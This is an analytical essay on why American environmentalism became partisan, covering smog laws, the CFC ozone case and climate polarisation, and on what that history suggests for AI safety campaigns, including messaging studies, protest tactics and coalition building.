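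Guber explains that politicians of both parties could follow public opinion at little risk, since smog bothered Republicans and Democrats alike. But public support was broader than it was strong. In 1974 the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Richard Gale predicted that businesses would resist once the costs became clear. They had already found some differences between the parties in Oregon's legislature. Downs had predicted that public attention would fade, and political scientists expected the party differences to grow as it did. By then, however, the laws were in force and the EPA was there to apply them.

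### A danger that began as a calculation

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

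Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reactions leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can repeat them and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

Americans nevertheless cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most spray cans. Only a few other countries did the same, and manufacturers were using more CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2% to 4%. A reasonable person could then have concluded that the alarm of the 1970s had been excessive.

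In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. None of the models had predicted this "hole", because they left out reactions on the surface of ice particles in polar clouds. The hole was a powerful signal event, since it suggested that the reassuring estimates could be badly wrong. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, while researchers were still making the flights over Antarctica that tied the hole to CFCs.

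Ozone loss was a personal danger because more ultraviolet light means more skin cancer. People could also help by buying a roll-on deodorant instead of a spray. When newspapers reported in 1987 that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty, people ridiculed him. But Europeans faced the same danger, and most of their governments did not ban CFC sprays in the 1970s, so fear of cancer cannot fully explain the American response.

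Limiting CFCs was also cheap. Spray cans could use other propellants, and a handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and could develop substitutes. American companies had already lost the aerosol market, so they had reason to want their foreign rivals to face limits too. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. It estimated benefits of over $1 trillion even if no other country took part. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in 1988, with Ronald Reagan's support.

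Climate change has none of these advantages. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, so cutting emissions affects nearly every industry and household. Most of the benefit from one country's cuts also goes to other countries. Suppose a country spends $100 billion to prevent $300 billion of damage worldwide, a tenth of it at home. It saves itself only $30 billion, so it loses $70 billion even though the world as a whole gains $200 billion. It therefore has good reason to wait for others to act, a reason the United States did not have with CFCs.

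### How far apart the parties are

In 1990 the House passed another clean air law by 401 votes to 25. Jim Inhofe, a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, was one of its sponsors. In 2015, by then a senator, he threw a snowball on the Senate floor to make fun of global warming.

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress by how often they vote as it recommends. Environmental Health News (2021) gives each party's average House score for 1980, and the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues* gives the averages for 2016. The other figures are from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports how many people think rising temperatures are due more to human pollution than to natural changes.

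| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the House, 1980 | 54% | 37% | 17 |
| Votes in the House, 2016 | 94% | 5% | 89 |
| Public blames human pollution, 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Public blames human pollution, 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

The League of Conservation Voters' scores exaggerate the disagreement in Congress. They leave out nearly all the votes on which members agree, according to the League's *National Environmental Scorecard 2025*. That edition also counts votes on subjects such as voter registration, which would divide the parties whatever they thought about pollution. Still, the League has never been neutral, and the same kind of scorecard showed a much smaller gap between the parties in 1980.

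Voters are less divided than politicians. The League gave the Republican leaders in the House an average score of 0, but 54% of Republicans in a March 2026 survey wanted the United States to take part in international efforts on climate change (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). Among Republicans under 30, 48% thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

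Republicans' beliefs about the cause of warming have also stopped changing. Kennedy and Pula report that 20% of them said in 2016 that the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, and 21% said so in 2026. The share of Democrats who said so rose from 66% to 75%, so the parties moved further apart on this question mainly because Democrats' views changed. These figures are lower than Gallup's partly because people could also answer that they were not sure or that there was no solid evidence of warming. Republicans have become less worried, though. Only 6% told Gallup in 2026 that they worried a great deal about climate change, the lowest share it has found.

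### Politicians, weather and the news

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) combined 74 American surveys into a quarterly index of concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. They then tested whether the index moved with extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, campaigning, the economy and statements by politicians.

One study found that politicians' statements and the economy had the largest effects on public concern about climate change. News coverage also had an effect, but it mostly followed the other two. Scientific information had very little effect, and extreme weather had none. *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012), a summary of the study, adds that Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* raised concern for about a year. Concern fell from late 2007 as Republicans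 questioned the danger, and fell again when they fought a climate bill in the Senate.

The study covers only 36 quarters, and the recession overlapped with the fight over the bill, so their effects are hard to separate. Politicians may also speak up when they see opinion moving their way. And the index measures concern among all Americans, not the gap between the parties. If Democrats had become more worried and Republicans less worried by the same amount, the index would not have moved.

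Weather may matter more than the study suggests. Gallup asked Americans in several years whether their winter had been unusually warm. In the three years when a solid majority said yes (2012, 2016 and 2017), the share who worried a great deal about climate change rose at least five percentage points from the year before. All three years came after the study ended, and a mild winter differs from a hurricane. But three years is a small sample, and in 2017 Donald Trump had just become president, which could have alarmed Democrats whatever the weather.

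People also react against politicians they dislike. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became sceptical about climate science largely because Democrats kept endorsing it. They compared nearly 200 polls with the content of news stories and found that scepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw a message from Democratic politicians supporting climate science gave more sceptical answers than Republicans who did not.

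The Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced* describes how the American news media covered climate change. Democratic politicians at times appeared in more than half of all stories about it, and Gore alone appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate stories in 2007. Republicans have recently appeared in fewer than a tenth of stories, and under George W. Bush less than 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on the science.

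The experiment is good evidence that hearing from Democrats can make Republicans more sceptical, but not that this caused most of the split. Its participants had already spent years learning where each party stood. A Republican who had never heard a Republican politician criticise climate policy might have reacted differently. Counting news stories also misses what people heard on talk radio or from friends. Brulle's team blames Republican politicians for lowering concern, and Merkley and Stecula blame Democratic ones for provoking a backlash, but both effects could be real, since voters may adopt one party's views while reacting against the other's.

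### Could environmentalists have avoided the split?

If politicians lead opinion, we still need to know why they divided over the environment. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, tried to explain why in a 2024 report. He first argues, in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, that the split came late. In the 1970s Democrats were about ten points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little on the environment. Support grew in both parties during the 1980s, faster among Republicans, and by 1990 the gap had almost closed. Republican support then fell sharply while Democratic support stayed about the same.

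Republicans had favoured small government since Reagan's election in 1980, so Heninger thinks this belief cannot explain a change that began ten years later. He points instead to two alliances. In the 1980s environmentalists and climate scientists worked closely with Democrats in Congress, especially Gore. From about 1989 fossil fuel companies allied with climate sceptics and, later, with conservative research institutes. Most of those institutes took no public position on climate change until the mid-1990s.

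Two failed policies then gave Republicans something to campaign against. In 1993 Bill Clinton's administration proposed an energy tax that exempted various industries but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit little carbon. Republicans won the House the next year. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously to reject any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for poor ones. A few months later Gore helped negotiate such a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol. Clinton signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it.

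Heninger concludes that the split was avoidable. He argues that environmentalists could have befriended Republican politicians and conservative institutes while many were still open to persuasion, and he has since offered this as advice to other movements, including the one concerned with AI. He also thinks the split did harm, because Congress passed most of the major environmental laws before it. The largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed without any Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress gutted its climate provisions, according to the League of Conservation Voters. However, the number of new laws might have fallen even without the split, since the basic ones already existed and the public's attention had moved on.

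*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the parties divided but finds little evidence that the environmental movement's choices caused the split. The reviewer objects that Heninger mostly rules out other explanations and adopts the one left, and that he does not show that environmentalists ignored Republicans. At least one large group, the Environmental Defense Fund, worked with Republicans when it helped George H. W. Bush's White House design the market in pollution permits that became part of the 1990 clean air law.

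The claim that the split was avoidable could mean that it would not have happened if the oil companies, Newt Gingrich's Republicans or Gore had acted differently, which is plausible. It could also mean that environmentalists could have prevented it, which is a stronger claim and does not follow from the first. A Republican senator from an oil state might have willingly met with environmentalists and still voted against the energy tax. To support the stronger claim, Heninger would need to compare Republicans whom environmentalists neglected, and who later turned against them, with similar Republicans whom environmentalists had courted.

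### Doubt, cost and sorting

Many writers blame the split between the parties on companies that paid to spread doubt about climate science. The timing fits, because in 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against climate policy. But the Breakthrough Institute found that people who denied climate change never appeared in more than a quarter of news articles about it, and their share declined over time. The coalition broke up in 2001, yet the gap between the parties kept growing. The coalition's money may have influenced mainly politicians, since donations and briefings can sway a senator without any voter hearing of them. If so, industry could have caused the split even though its message seldom reached the public directly.

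Another explanation for the parties' split is the cost of the remedies, and the reviewer of Heninger's report favours a version of it. On this view, fossil fuel companies and environmentalists were both powerful and had conflicting interests, so each was bound to find a party to represent it. In the 1980s nobody had yet proposed a climate policy that would seriously hurt the companies, so the two groups did not clash over climate change. This explains why Republicans could support the Montreal Protocol and oppose Kyoto ten years later without changing their principles. It also fits Kahan's finding that people judge the science partly by the remedy proposed.

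The parties have drawn apart on many issues besides the environment. Some of the gap on climate could have opened without anyone changing their mind about it, because people switch parties for other reasons. Suppose each party has 100 supporters, of whom 72 Democrats and 52 Republicans blame human pollution for warming, as in 2001. If 19 Democrats who disagree swap parties with 19 Republicans who agree, the numbers become 91 and 33, close to what Gallup found in 2026.

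Such sorting is too slow to explain all of the division between the parties. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the debate over the Kyoto Protocol in the autumn of 1997. Strong Democrats moved towards the Clinton administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it, while overall opinion hardly changed. Few people can have switched parties in those months. Sorting also does not explain why the environment divides Americans so much more than most issues do. In a Pew survey that AI Impacts cites, the parties differed by 47 points on whether protecting the environment should be a top priority, about ten points more than on any issue unrelated to the environment.

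No single dramatic event divided the parties. According to Quartz's *What it will take to get Republicans and Democrats to agree*, the political scientist David Karol concluded that the division reinforced itself, as voters and allied groups adopted politicians' positions and pushed them further. A small difference in 1990 could therefore have grown into a large one, whatever first caused it.

Comparing countries is the best check on these explanations. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 rich countries whether they would change how they lived and worked to help limit climate change. AI Impacts reports that the gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the United States as in any other country surveyed. Seven countries, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, had no significant gap. France and South Korea are generally about as politically divided as the United States,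 which counts against sorting as the main explanation. Cost alone does not explain the pattern, because cutting emissions is expensive in those countries too.

But where left and right differed, people on the left were more willing to change, so the issue seems to appeal more to the left even if it need not divide a country. The United States also produces far more oil and gas than France or Japan and lets companies spend more freely on politics, so its fossil fuel industry had more to lose and more ways to fight. Researchers could test this by checking whether the left-right gap is larger in countries that produce more fossil fuel per person.

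Agreement between parties in other countries may not last. Britain's Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a few votes against it, and Conservative governments kept it for 14 years. By October 2025 the Conservatives were in opposition and argued that climate targets made energy too expensive, and their leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised that month to repeal the act.

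## What environmental campaigns can teach campaigns about AI

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but few of them vote on the issue. Environmentalists turned similar public support into laws around 1970 and later lost the support of one of the two parties, so several writers have looked to their history for advice. These writers advise AI campaigners to keep supporters in both parties, talk about harms people can picture, protest, and build a mass movement. These recommendations partly conflict. Protests may make it harder to keep support in both parties, for example, because many of the groups now organising them against AI are on the left.

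### Keeping friends in both parties

In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Jeffrey Heninger mainly advises campaigners to make allies in both parties, including congressional staff and the research institutes that advise each party. He recommends that they keep trying even after one party starts to turn against them, since the split can get much worse. He also warns against taking up allies' unrelated causes. Suppose 70% of people want safety tests for AI, and the campaign takes two other positions, each shared by half the public. If opinions on the three issues were independent, only about 18% of people would agree with the campaign on all of them. Political opinions tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but most of those people would belong to one party.

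The national walkout of 20 October 2026 ran this risk. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and better rules from Congress. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a web page by the organiser, Irreplaceable, lists the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and a campaign called Schools Drop ICE among its partners. ICE is the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. A conservative who favoured a freeze might not have wanted to march with these groups.

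However, the walkout cannot have caused the ideological gap on AI, which was already 17 points wide in September. Trump's dismissal of the danger, which campaigners cannot control, may have contributed more. The gap is still much smaller than the one over climate change, but the climate gap was about as small in 2001.

Politicians had not clearly taken sides on AI before the midterm elections. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that neither party was willing to take advantage of public mistrust of AI companies. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. Alliances on the right have also worked. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht) credits Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the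 Republican senator Marsha Blackburn with helping to defeat a proposal to stop states from making their own AI laws, which 99 senators voted against.

Heninger admits that one movement's history may be a poor guide to another's. His advice is still sensible, because talking to Republican staff has little downside and a party split would be hard to reverse. Turning away allies on the left would have a bigger downside, since they can get people to protest.

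### Jobs, children or extinction

Campaigners also disagree about whether to mention extinction at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast things can grow, and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover.

A survey in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among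 people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages but does not show how well any of them works. If everyone found the jobs messages slightly more compelling than the extinction ones, the jobs messages would win every time the two appeared together. Both might still persuade almost the same number of people to write to Congress, or neither might persuade anyone. Each theme also has only three messages, so the wording of one can shift the theme's average. One line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality pulled down the average for mental health.

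The researchers work for campaigning and policy bodies (the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State). They favour a campaign about everyday harms, so it would be useful for someone with no stake in the result to repeat the test.

Their own focus groups give another reason for doubt, because people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even those who write to Congress about jobs may ask for better unemployment benefits, which would do nothing to keep AI under human control.

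The claim that people avoid thinking about death is also doubtful. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public. They explain this exception by noting that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This explanation supports their argument about familiarity but not the one about death, since the film was about mass death.

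Some critics also object that extinction warnings might distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read headlines about catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

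The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result was borderline after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Campaigners can probably mention extinction without making people care less about bias. The experiments do not show whether the same is true of Congress, which has time for only a few bills.

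A long argument may change people's views more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. The rise looks large partly because people chose from seven broad ranges, so a few changed answers could move the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

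These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and before anyone had spoken, their median estimate was ten times that of AI researchers in 2023. They were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, which had no comparison group. The most interesting result is that of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the danger, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

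The results of the Harvard survey and the message test are compatible, because an hour's argument may persuade someone who would ignore a one-sentence warning. But neither study measured what people did afterwards. A better test would randomly assign people to see a message about jobs, a message about extinction or no message, then count how many in each group email their representative in favour of the same safety law.

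### What disruptive protest does to support

Protests about AI are still small. In September 2026, the month of the insiders' warnings, about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). PauseAI, which wants a moratorium on the most advanced systems, held a march in London that November. Anadolu Agency put the turnout in the hundreds (*Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*), and Mills (2026) put it at around 1,000 (*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Hundreds more marched in London with the climate group Extinction Rebellion on 5 December.

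Some activists have tried more drastic protests to get attention. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how Michaël Trazzi, frustrated by a brief PauseAI protest, went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Others might block roads or damage property, as some climate activists have. Such tactics could hurt moderate campaigners by association or help them by making them look reasonable. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect.

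*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with a total of 2,772 participants. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate group whose description was always the same. In the climate experiment, the first group either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at cars. Average support for the moderate group was 69 points after the peaceful version and 73 after the violent one, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The effect was the same size in the animal rights experiment. Radical tactics reduced support for the groups that used them.

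In the experiments, extreme demands, as opposed to extreme tactics, had almost no effect on support for the moderates. This gives little support to the argument, made by some AI campaigners, that calling for a complete halt makes a modest law look reasonable.

The effect of a real protest is harder to measure. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the motorway around London. YouGov questioned the same 1,415 adults before and after, and support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, though they did not become more supportive of climate policies. But a UN climate conference was taking place at the time, and anyone who followed it closely may have heard more about both groups.

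The largest experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found that moderates gained nothing from extreme protests. It showed French people a peaceful march, an office occupation, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure, and compared them with a control group. The more extreme the protest, the less willing the 8,001 participants were to support the activists, join the climate movement or back climate policies.

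Other researchers found that disruption hurts the activists but not their cause. Joly found this for protests that obstruct the public. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports the same from studies of 178 Australian students and 511 Britons. Samples of that size can easily miss a small effect. If half of the 511 had read about each kind of protest, the study would have detected a fall in support of a tenth of a standard deviation only about one time in five. The French experiment, split evenly into five groups, would have detected it about four times in five.

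How moderates talk about radicals may explain part of the disagreement. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrians, a radical group increased support for a moderate one only when the moderates distanced themselves from it.

That may be difficult for people who work on AI safety. Leicht argues that the public will not distinguish research groups from protesters, especially if the same donors fund both. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack. YouGov polled Americans about AI and extinction shortly before the attack and again in September, but too much else happened between the polls to tell whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

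Protest may affect how much attention people give an issue more than it affects their opinion of it. The roadblocks of another British group, Insulate Britain, were unpopular, but Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, credits them with making home insulation a prominent issue. Most people already agree with campaigners for AI safety but give the issue little attention, so the campaigners might accept some dislike if protest made the issue more prominent. Protest would do them more harm than good if people also turned against the policies, as they did in France.

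### The campaign against modified crops as a model

European campaigners against GM crops achieved something close to what PauseAI wants when the EU stopped approving new products for several years. They didn't need a disaster, and their protests were often small and theatrical. Activists dressed as superheroes once took over the offices of the seed company Monsanto. The campaigners' success is encouraging for the movement to pause AI, whose marches attract hundreds of people.

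But opponents of GM crops had allies in power, including Green parties in several governments, while neither major American party supports pausing AI. GM opponents could also pressure supermarkets, which lost little by dropping GM ingredients. No retailer has similar power over AI, and many people would miss it if it disappeared from their phones and offices.

The EU's rules also made it easier to stop a crop than it would be to stop AI. A group of national governments could block approvals for the whole EU, whereas a lasting pause in AI would need nearly every country capable of building the most advanced systems to agree. If ten governments each had an even chance of opposing a technology, independently of the rest, at least five would oppose it 62% of the time, but all ten would do so only about once in 1,000 times. The United States might be able to begin a pause alone, because of its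 influence over the supply of advanced chips, but that pause would be useful only until other countries caught up.

Some activists destroyed experimental crops. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. But companies had little reason to test crops they could not sell, so the halt in approvals may explain much of the fall. Sabotaging data centres or chip factories would be a poor way to seek a similar result, because it could provoke a severe government response and drive away potential supporters while the movement is still small.

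### A mass movement or many small groups

People who worry about catastrophic AI have mostly tried to persuade officials and companies in private. This had some success, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump rescinded that order. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million. Transformer argues that experts cannot match that kind of power without voters, workers and customers on their side.

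On this view, campaigns can recruit them by appealing to worries they already have about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says these worries all have the same cause, an industry whose leaders answer to nobody. McCoy also expects Congress to pass AI laws whatever safety researchers do, and thinks those laws will reflect the demands of whoever has organised.

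The climate movement contains many groups that disagree about tactics, but Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that their shared goal of limiting warming holds the movement together. Opponents of AI do not yet share a goal. A screenwriter may want control over scripts, a homeowner may want a data centre moved, and a safety researcher may want limits on systems that nobody has built. A law could fully meet the first two demands without addressing the third.

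Leicht opposes building a mass movement, mainly because simple demands don't suit a fast-changing technical problem. People join for a demand they can remember, and may feel betrayed if their leaders change it. For example, Leicht argues that a pause on systems more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, would already have been unworkable by 2025. A fixed limit on the computing power used to train a model has the same weakness, because developers also improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer.

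AI campaigners would also find it hard to tell whether they were winning. Road safety groups can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can see whether deaths are falling, but AI campaigners have no comparable way to measure the risk of extinction. If a company stopped releasing its strongest models and used them only internally, campaigners might count this as a success although the danger had grown.

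Environmental law offers a partial solution to the problem of outdated demands. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to set limits for common pollutants, which the agency could revise as evidence improved. Earth Day participants did not need to know how much sulphur dioxide was safe. An AI movement could likewise demand that an independent agency approve every powerful model before a company uses it, even internally, and leave the tests to the agency. This would work only if the agency could resist pressure from the companies and hire people who understood the newest models.

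Leicht also worries that donors' money would make genuine public support look bought. He argues that senators defended the states' right to regulate AI because they believed the opposition to the proposal was spontaneous. He prefers narrow groups with their own cause, such as artists who care about copyright, or the youth organisation Encode, which has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups find it easier to stick to one message, but each may stop once it has what it wants. For example, parents who win an age limit for chatbots have no particular reason to then campaign for tests of superhuman AI.

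Leicht wrote in 2025, when safety groups could still choose whether to start a movement. By the end of 2026, Extinction Rebellion and the organisers of the October walkout were building one anyway. Safety researchers can now only decide whether to join it and try to influence its demands.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* advises campaigners to be patient, building organisations and winning small victories while they wait for technical advances that make stronger laws practical. Climate campaigners had 36 years between the first World Climate Conference in 1979 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Even the much quicker campaign against CFCs took 13 years to get from a calculation to a treaty. Evan Hubinger's warning was about the next decade. If the danger is that close, a campaign as slow as either of these could come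 too late. The essay accepts that AI will probably move faster than climate change, and that governments may have to slow it down.

Pollution was also easier to see, and scientists can measure the Earth's temperature. There is no agreed measure of how close AI is to escaping human control, and the only visible result of a successful campaign would be the absence of a catastrophe. Ozone depletion is a closer comparison because it was also only a prediction at first. But the hole over Antarctica appeared while there was still time to act, whereas an AI catastrophe might come without such a warning.

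Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, just as a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. This makes AI easier to regulate than greenhouse gases, which come from farms, cars and nearly every home. But DuPont, which made CFCs, had many other products, while OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell except AI. Second Thoughts also doubts that safe AI will ever become cheaper than unsafe AI, the way solar power became cheaper than coal.

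The greatest difference between environmental and AI campaigns may be that the heads of AI companies warn of the danger themselves. For decades few people in the oil industry would admit that climate change was a problem, so campaigners first had to prove that it was. AI campaigners can quote the executives. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, found this situation suspicious, and remarked that if people worried about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

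An executive's warning is also a poor guide to what the executive's colleagues will do when a bill reaches Congress. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for slower development in September 2026, but another OpenAI executive, Greg Brockman, is a backer of Leading the Future, which was set up to oppose candidates who do not support the industry's agenda.
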